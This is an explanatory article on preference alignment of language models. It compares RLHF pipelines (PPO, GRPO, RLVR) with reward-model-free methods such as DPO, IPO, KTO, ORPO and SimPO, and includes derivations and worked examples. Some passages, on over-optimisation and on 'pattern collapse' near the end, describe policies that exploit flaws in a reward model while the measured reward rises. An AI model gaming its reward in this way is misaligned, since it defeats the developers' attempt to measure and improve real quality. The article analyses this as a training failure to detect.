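# Preference alignment without a reward model, compared with reinforcement learning: reproducibility, cost and accessibility

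## What does a reinforcement-learning alignment pipeline consist of?

Preference alignment is a late stage of a language model's training in which developers use judgements about which of two responses is better to change how the model answers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text well but answers questions unreliably. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

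Developers use preference judgements in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second network, the reward model, to score responses, and then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses that score well. Direct methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the language model on the judgements themselves, without a reward model or any reinforcement learning (RL). DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, which is older, so this section describes RLHF first.

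That pipeline took shape at OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI built ChatGPT, released in late 2022, in nearly the same way, and groups outside the large laboratories had great difficulty copying it. OpenAI had published 64,832 of its summary comparisons, but its *Learning to summarize with human feedback* conceded that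 not every researcher had the necessary computing power. RL on the 6.7-billion-parameter model alone took about 320 GPU-days. Lambert, who built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT's release, recalls that open groups could not afford preference data at $100,000 to $1 million, and that many companies doubted they needed RLHF at all. The well-known open models of early 2023, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, were trained only to imitate examples.

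### Policy, imitation and preference pairs

For a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. It calculates this one token at a time and multiplies the token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over possible actions. Here the language model is the policy and a complete response is one action. The methods described below all move probability from some responses to others.

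Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of these methods. People write good responses, or take them from a stronger model, and training raises the probability of each token in them. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that the prompt's tokens don't count towards the loss. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped develop, used about a million examples, most of them written by other models.

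The SFT loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different synonym. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as a reason for going beyond imitation. SFT also doesn't show the model any responses to avoid.

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses at a time, because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs for one reading of the prompt. They collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. Two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so any method that turns these labels into a score has to treat each one as uncertain evidence.

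### Training the reward model

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that one item beats another with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

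where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

The model is a simplification. It gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it treats labellers who want different things as if they were one person. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

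To build a reward model, developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer, the one that outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. That amounts to minimising, over all the pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points lower. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores towards the right order.

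Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs together, because the same response appeared in many pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a separate test with five groups of labellers, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate. The next stage therefore optimises the policy against a score that is wrong about more than a quarter of individual comparisons.

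### The objective

The RL stage looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The first term is the reward model's average score for responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before RL, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log[π(y | x) / ref(y | x)], where π(y | x) and ref(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to response y given prompt x. If the policy produces a response four times as often as the reference model would, the log-ratio is 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.14 points.

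β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it move a long way for a modest gain in score. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for having the penalty at all. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of response, and it keeps responses close to the kind on which the reward model trained, where its scores mean something.

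OpenAI also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak by training policies with different values of β and having labellers judge the results. Quality rose at first, but further optimisation made the summaries worse while the predicted reward kept rising, a problem known as over-optimisation. One over-optimised summary, of a post by a man wondering whether 28 is too old for gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

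RL had lowered InstructGPT's results on several public language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the training objective for ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. This reversed most of the decline, and labellers liked the responses no less than before.

### One step of PPO

The formula defines the goal but not how to reach it. The reward depends on text that the policy samples token by token, and a training program cannot simply differentiate through that sampling as it does through an ordinary loss. RL algorithms instead use samples to estimate how to adjust the policy. The early pipelines used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats the following cycle. The scores in it are invented.

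1. The training program draws a batch of prompts. These need no human labels; InstructGPT's RL stage used 31,000.
2. The policy generates a response to each prompt. Such a response is a rollout. The program records the probability of every token in it at the moment of sampling.
3. The reward model scores each finished rollout. Say that one of them gets 1.8.
4. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the program subtracts β times the log-ratio, token by token. If the penalties add up to 0.2, a reward of 1.6 remains.
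5. A further network, the critic (also called the value function), predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. If it predicted 1.0 at the start, the rollout did 0.6 better than expected. That difference is the advantage. PPO usually blends several such differences along the response, so that each token receives an advantage of its own.
6. The program updates the policy, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one. It also updates the critic, to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that came in.

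The cycle then starts again with fresh rollouts from the changed policy. Stiennon and colleagues ran it for a million rollouts.

Step 5 subtracts an expected reward, known as a baseline, because raw rewards don't measure how good a response is relative to others for the same prompt. If every response to an easy prompt scores between 4 and 5, a program that reinforced everything above zero would reinforce even the worst of them. Subtracting the baseline removes most of this noise and, if done properly, does not bias the average direction of the update.

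The update in step 6 is "clipped". Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the program sampled it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 at sampling stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of rollouts, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the entire run.

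PPO needs four networks at once, each a language model or an adapted copy of one. Training updates the policy and the critic, and uses only the outputs of the reward model and the reference model, which stay frozen. In their summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, critic and reward model of the same size, and started the critic as a copy of the reward model. They kept the critic's weights separate from the policy's because, early in training, updates to a shared network could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

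### Doing without the critic

Later researchers most wanted to remove the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives two reasons. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a similar amount of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the reward model scores only the finished response while the critic has to predict accurately at every token.

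REINFORCE, which predates PPO by decades, belongs to a family of algorithms that don't use a critic. It subtracts a baseline from the reward and multiplies the result by the direction in which the response becomes more likely. The baseline can be as simple as an average of recent rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a version for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each. That average estimates how good a response to the prompt is likely to be, which a critic would otherwise predict.

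Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in the same paper, combines that idea with PPO's clipped update. For each prompt it samples a group of rollouts and computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain inflation to a ten-year-old" and a reward model scores four rollouts −1, 0, 1 and 4. The mean score is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.87.

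| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −1.07 | −2.67 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −0.53 | −1.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1.60 | 4.00 |

Every token in rollout D becomes more likely, every token in A and B becomes less likely, and C has no effect. If the reward model had scored all four rollouts ten points higher, the advantages would be the same. This suits a Bradley-Terry reward model, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful, and *DeepSeekMath* makes the same point. The RLOO column is the third column multiplied by 4/3, so the two methods differ only in scale within one group.

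Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of different prompts, because it enlarges the advantages when the scores in a group are close together. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division for this reason. However, omitting it gives less weight to hard prompts where only one rollout in many succeeds, and the model may learn the most from those prompts.

GRPO needs one fewer large network, but it is less precise within a response because good and bad sentences in the same rollout get the same advantage. It also needs more rollouts per prompt. DeepSeek sampled 64 for each question. With GRPO, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek used GRPO again for the much larger model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

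It is unclear how much PPO's extra components contribute in this setting. PPO was designed for agents that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can be ruinous. A language model is already competent when this training starts, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point. Lambert points out that many teams take only one update per batch, in which case ρ always equals 1 and the clip never takes effect.

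### Doing without the reward model

For some prompts, a program can check whether a response is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert and colleagues coined for Tülu 3 in 2024, such a program replaces the reward model. When prompted for the sum of all primes below 20, for example, the policy receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the response against a set of tests. The rest of the RL stage, with its rollouts, advantages and updates, stays the same.

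If rewards are 0 or 1 and one rollout in a group of four is correct, that rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

RLVR and GRPO often appear together, but RLVR specifies where the reward comes from, while GRPO specifies how to turn it into an update. DeepSeek's first GRPO runs used a learned reward model, and the Tülu 3 team ran RLVR with PPO, including its critic. Many teams that train on verifiable problems also drop the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematical reasoning, does this, and its training objective requires only one of PPO's four networks, the policy.

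| Network | RLHF with PPO | RLHF with GRPO | RLVR with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | trained | trained |
| Critic | trained | none | none |
| Reward model | frozen | frozen | none (a program checks answers) |
| Reference model | frozen | frozen | frozen, or none without a KL penalty |

RLVR has driven most of the recent growth in RL for language models, including the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, but it works only where a program can check the response. No program can settle whether an explanation of inflation is clear, or whether a reply to an anxious person strikes the right tone. DeepSeek returned to learned preferences in the last stage of R1's training, using verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. Direct methods offer an alternative to RLHF for those general requests, where the only evidence of quality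 is that somebody preferred one response to another.

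## How do direct methods learn from preferences without a reward model?

The RL stage of RLHF searches by trial and error for the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty. A short formula also gives that policy exactly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) used the formula to turn the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy itself. One stage of supervised training then replaces both reward modelling and RL.

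### The derivation

For a single prompt x, RLHF maximises the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ref(y | x)],

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of log[π(y | x) / ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms combine into

log[π(y | x) / (ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β))].

The average of this would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values over all possible responses don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function:

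Z(x) = sum over all y of ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so bringing it in only shifts the objective by a constant. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

π*(y | x) = ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

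Suppose that only three responses are possible and that β is 1. Z(x) is then the sum of the fourth column, 2.79.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The best policy keeps some probability on every response the reference model might give and shifts the rest towards those with high rewards. Halving β would raise C's share to 0.80.

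The formula is older than DPO. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive it from discrete choice theory, for a decision maker who maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default. It is of little direct use for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The 128,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 allows more than 10^510 different responses of 100 tokens.

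Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the term cancels:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(β log[π*(chosen) / ref(chosen)] − β log[π*(rejected) / ref(rejected)]).

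In the table, the log-ratio is 0.97 for C and −0.03 for B. The difference of 1.00 equals the difference between their rewards, even though the calculation does not use Z(x).

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, exactly as for a reward model. For each pair,

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen) / ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / ref(rejected)]).

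This is the reward model's loss with β times a log-ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They also proved that any reward function can be written in this form after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the best policy. Lambert thinks people often misunderstand DPO, which does learn a reward model, expressed through the policy's own probabilities.

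### What one update does

To compute the loss, a program runs both responses through the policy and the reference model and adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under each model. The program doesn't generate any text. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so the program can calculate them once, before training starts.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 relative to the reference model, while that of the rejected response has fallen by 1. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin between them is 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, which gives a loss of 0.554. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693.

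A rise of 2 in log-probability makes the chosen response about 7.4 times as likely as before. This increase is spread over the whole response, so in a response of 200 tokens, the average token's probability rises by only about 1%.

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the update, has three parts:

gradient of the loss = −β × sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)].

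The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response higher and small when they rank the chosen response higher by a wide margin.

| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
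|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.57 |
| +20 | −10 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate if they left the weight out. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted update can keep lowering the probability of rejected responses long after the policy has learned to distinguish them from preferred ones.

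DPO's loss has no separate KL penalty, but a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference model, though only through the responses in the dataset. It does this by making the weight on a pair fall sooner as the two log-ratios move apart. The weight reaches 0.1 at a gap of 22 when β is 0.1, and at a gap of 4.4 when β is 0.5. The second and third rows of the table have the same loss, even though the chosen response has become less likely in one of them, because only the gap between the log-ratios affects the loss.

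In the standard method, developers sample two responses per prompt from the SFT model, have people label the one they prefer, and use that same model as the reference. Developers who reuse a public dataset often lack the model that wrote its responses. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues. They first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses alone and used it as the reference, so that the reference had at least been trained on similar text.

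### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under certain assumptions, but real training runs with the two methods may still produce different models.

One assumption is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score and predicts how often one response is preferred to another from the gap between their scores. Circular preferences don't fit this model, and neither do some consistent rankings. Suppose that people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure implies a lead of one point, so A should lead C by two and win 88% of the time. If A in fact beats C only 73% of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three figures. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that training a larger model does not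 remove this error. RLHF has the same weakness if its reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so the problem is no reason to prefer one method over the other.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution. Real networks use the same weights for every prompt and response, so raising one probability changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then learns the closest implicit reward the network can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each kind of pair appears in the data.

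Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, and people usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ. With β at 2 and a starting probability of one third for each response, the probability of the best response falls to about 19% and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88. RL with a reward model that had learned the three rewards correctly would have lowered θ.

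The example is deliberately extreme, and it favours RLHF by assuming an accurate reward model. But it shows that DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited, perfectly labelled data. Gopalan and colleagues also built a modified loss, AuxDPO, with extra variables that let the implicit reward fit the data more freely. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO predicted held-out preferences better than DPO.

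DPO and RLHF both inherit a limitation from the KL penalty, which preserves the reference model's faults along with its strengths. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen one's true reward is 0.3 points higher, and β is 0.1. The optimum multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by e³, or about 20, so the rejected one is still five times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods optimise different objectives in such cases. Their own formulas make this hard to accept, because the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response is more likely, and they acknowledge that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected response here.

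Finally, the equivalence holds only if there are enough preference pairs to cover the responses the policy might give. Unlike PPO, DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset.

### IPO: a target for the margin

Several later methods keep a supervised loss on preference data but change one or two parts of DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), proposed by Azar and colleagues in 2023, replaces DPO's logistic loss (the −log sigmoid of the margin).

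That loss never reaches zero. According to *SLIME* (2026), if one response always beats the other, DPO drives the difference between their implicit rewards towards infinity and the KL constraint stops having any effect. This is common because most datasets have only one label per pair, so the preferred response appears to always win.

IPO uses a squared error instead. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it as

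IPO loss = (log[π(chosen) / ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / ref(rejected)] − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ has the role of β. With τ at 0.1, the target for the gap between the log-ratios is 5. The pair from the earlier example, with a gap of 3, has a loss of 4, down from 25 at the start. If the gap grows to 8, the loss rises to 9 and the next update narrows it again. DPO's loss at a gap of 8 would be 0.371 and still falling.

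IPO's squared error comes from a change in the objective. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a general family in which the policy maximises some increasing function of its probability of winning a comparison, minus a KL penalty. If the function is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the solution is the same as DPO's. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% then adds 2.3 points, a large reward for a trivial improvement. IPO uses the win probability itself, so the same step adds 0.009 and the Bradley-Terry assumption is unnecessary. IPO still needs preference pairs, a reference model and a prior SFT stage.

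### KTO: single labels in place of pairs

Preference pairs are expensive to collect. Chatbot users rarely compare two answers to the same question, but many will click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for this kind of data, where each example is one response labelled desirable or undesirable.

They had reason to think such a simple signal would be enough from an earlier experiment, in which they applied PPO's clipped loss to a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This method matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B, but it was sensitive to its settings.

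The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually give losses more weight. In KTO, the outcome is a response's log-ratio, log[π(y | x) / ref(y | x)]. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the log-ratio of an average response from the current policy. The loss is

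- λ_D × [1 − sigmoid(β × (log-ratio − z))] for a desirable response, and
- λ_U × [1 − sigmoid(β × (z − log-ratio))] for an undesirable one.

With β at 0.1, z at 1 and both λs at 1, a desirable response with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of 0.475, and an undesirable one with a log-ratio of −1 has a loss of 0.450. Both losses start at 0.5. The two λs let developers correct for uneven data, for example by raising λ_U if complaints are rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed up to 90% of the desirable examples and still matched DPO.

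KTO's loss has no logarithm around the sigmoid, so it flattens out at both ends. An example far from the reference point therefore has little influence, even if the policy gets it wrong. DPO, by contrast, gives almost full weight to a pair that the policy gets badly wrong. KTO's flatter loss protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it also gives little weight to some correct examples that are hard to learn.

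KTO keeps the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could skip the SFT stage if the pretrained model was good enough, whereas DPO always needed SFT for its best results.

### ORPO: preference training inside SFT

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from a side effect of SFT. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from a preference dataset, the rejected responses also became more likely, in some cases more so than the chosen ones. SFT teaches a model the general style of a conversation, which good and bad answers mostly share.

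Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) therefore adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

ORPO loss = SFT loss on the chosen response + λ × (−log sigmoid(log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])).

The odds of a response are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Using this mean keeps long responses from being at a disadvantage. If P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty before weighting is 0.511. The SFT loss for the chosen response is 0.693 per token. Hong and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the penalty contributes much less to the total loss than imitation does.

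A single training run on preference pairs takes the place of both SFT and DPO and uses no reference model. The SFT term partly replaces the reference model by pulling the policy towards sensible text.

### SimPO: the policy's own probability as the reward

DPO's implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model, but the finished policy generates responses without the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that a DPO-trained policy often gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, even though the chosen one has the higher implicit reward.

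Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the mismatch by defining the reward as β times the average log-probability per token. For responses with n(chosen) and n(rejected) tokens,

SimPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × log π(chosen) / n(chosen) − β × log π(rejected) / n(rejected) − γ).

Dividing by length matters because every additional token lowers a response's total log-probability. The margin γ is the lead the chosen response should have. If the average log-probability is −0.6 for the chosen response and −0.9 for the rejected one, and β is 2, the chosen response leads by 0.6. With γ at 0.5, the loss is 0.644, compared with 0.437 without the margin, so the pair still has a substantial effect on training. Unlike IPO's target, γ doesn't limit the lead, so a larger lead always lowers the loss.

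SimPO uses ordinary preference pairs and normally starts from an SFT model. It has no reference model, so its loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved, and the developer has to control that through the learning rate and the length of training. Omitting the reference model also saves memory in standard implementations, although *SimPO* (2024) notes that DPO can use as little memory if it runs the reference model separately.

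| Method | Data | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | yes | yes | |
| IPO | pairs | yes | yes | squared loss with a target gap |
| KTO | single responses with a good or bad label | yes | sometimes unnecessary | no pairing |
| ORPO | pairs | no | no | preference penalty added to the SFT loss |
| SimPO | pairs | no | yes | average log-probability as the reward, plus a margin |

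Dozens of other variants exist, and many differ less than their names suggest. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, reduced 33 preference methods to a standard algebraic form where possible. Ten of them, including DPO, shared one form, although some of the ten came from game theory and were derived quite differently from DPO. IPO and KTO were distinct from DPO. The analysis grouped ORPO with SimPO even though only ORPO contains an SFT term, so two methods in the same class are not necessarily interchangeable in practice. Lambert considers the choice among these algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

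### Fresh responses from the current policy

All of these losses can use offline data, which developers collect once, before training. As the policy changes during training, the responses in the dataset may no longer resemble what it would write. If a stronger model wrote those responses, they may have differed from the policy's own from the start.

Iterative DPO addresses this by working in rounds:

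1. The current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt.
2. A labeller picks a better and a worse one.
3. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs.
4. The updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

Online DPO shortens the cycle to a single batch. In both cases the DPO loss stays the same and the program needs no advantages or critic, but it has to generate text during training, which offline DPO avoids.

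The labeller can be a person, though waiting for people slows down every round. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes a move towards using language models as judges. In "self-rewarding" training, the policy judges its own responses. The labeller can also be a conventional reward model. Discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO), one of the methods Lambert covers, trains on new pairs labelled this way.

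Changing the source of the responses can also change the optimal policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimal policy for a given set of preferences, reference model and sampling distribution. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the policy is flexible enough, the sampling distribution doesn't affect the optimum with unlimited data. Otherwise, the optimum is a compromise that favours the most frequent response pairs, and each round of iterative training shifts it.

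According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising IPO's loss on online preference data is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. The policy competes against itself for the labeller's preference until no change would improve its results, after accounting for the KL penalty. This works even when preferences are circular and no response is preferred to all the others.

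### Reward models behind the data

"Reward-model-free" describes only the training loss. The preference data still often comes from another model's judgement, and sometimes from a reward model in the strict sense. For example, in the first DPO paper's experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive of two texts, then trained on those choices with DPO.

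Most of the popular datasets for direct methods are now synthetic. Lambert traces the practice to UltraFeedback, in which a strong language model rated the outputs of other models. The Tülu 3 team expanded that approach and included responses from the model they were training. A language model judge has biases, and a model trained with DPO learns them as if they were human preferences. Song lists biases toward long answers, answers from the judge's own model family, and whichever answer comes first.

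Some developers label preference pairs without a judge. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen responses came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from its 0.6-billion-parameter version. The labels rest on the assumption that the larger model writes the better answer. According to delta learning, the theory behind this approach, the contrast between the two responses matters more than the exact source of either. The approach uses no reward model, but the policy still depends on whatever training made the larger Qwen model good.

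### Where GRPO fits

RLVR with GRPO also works without a learned reward model, and its updates resemble DPO's. If a fraction p of the rollouts in a group are correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the GRPO update (ignoring clipping and any KL penalty) simplifies to

√(p(1 − p)) × (average gradient of correct rollouts − average gradient of incorrect rollouts).

Like DPO, GRPO makes some responses to a prompt more likely and others less likely. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, concluded that GRPO is "secretly" DPO, with pairs that the policy generates as it trains. To test the idea, they cut the group from 16 rollouts to two, which is too few for a reliable average but enough to contrast one response with another. The smaller version kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar proof that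 the GRPO and DPO gradients combine the same pairwise differences with different positive weights.

Gaikwad disagrees about those weights. In GRPO, the advantages of a correct and an incorrect rollout differ by 2.31 if one rollout in four is correct, and by 2 if two are. The weight on a pair therefore depends on the other responses in its group, and no rewriting of DPO's loss can reproduce that. The two positions are compatible, because GRPO and DPO push in similar directions on a given pair but have different objectives. The experiment by Wu and colleagues also covers only problems with checkable answers.

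*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that DPO can learn only from preferences, while RL algorithms accept any reward, including the output of a program. Developers can partly work around this limitation of DPO by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one to form a preference.

Using a reward model and using RL are therefore separate choices, and all four combinations exist. The least familiar is a reward model without RL. Its simplest form is best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes N responses and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues used it as a baseline with N as high as 128. Best-of-N sampling requires no further training of the SFT model, but generating each answer takes N times as much computation.

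| | No RL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward model** | best-of-N sampling; online or iterative DPO with a reward model as labeller | RLHF with PPO or GRPO |
| **No learned reward model** | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO on labels from people or an AI judge | RLVR with GRPO or PPO |

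## Which failure points of the pipeline does each direct method remove?

Every part of an RL pipeline can fail, and many failures don't stop training. The reward may even rise while the model gets worse. A direct method avoids the failures caused by the parts it leaves out. RL pipelines have also dropped some parts since the first RLHF pipelines, so a weakness of PPO in 2023 may not be a weakness of RL today.

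### The reward model

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives the best early account of these failures. Few open implementations of RLHF existed then, and the team wanted to know why PPO runs so often failed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with standard PPO. The loss converged and the reward rose, but evaluations by humans and GPT-4 showed no matching improvement in the responses. The policy had learned to repeat patterns that the reward model scored too highly, which the team called pattern collapse.

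The reward and loss curves, which most people would watch, did not show this, but three other measurements did. The KL divergence from the SFT model rose, responses grew longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, so a low value for the policy's own responses means that they have become formulaic. The distribution of rewards also developed a long tail.

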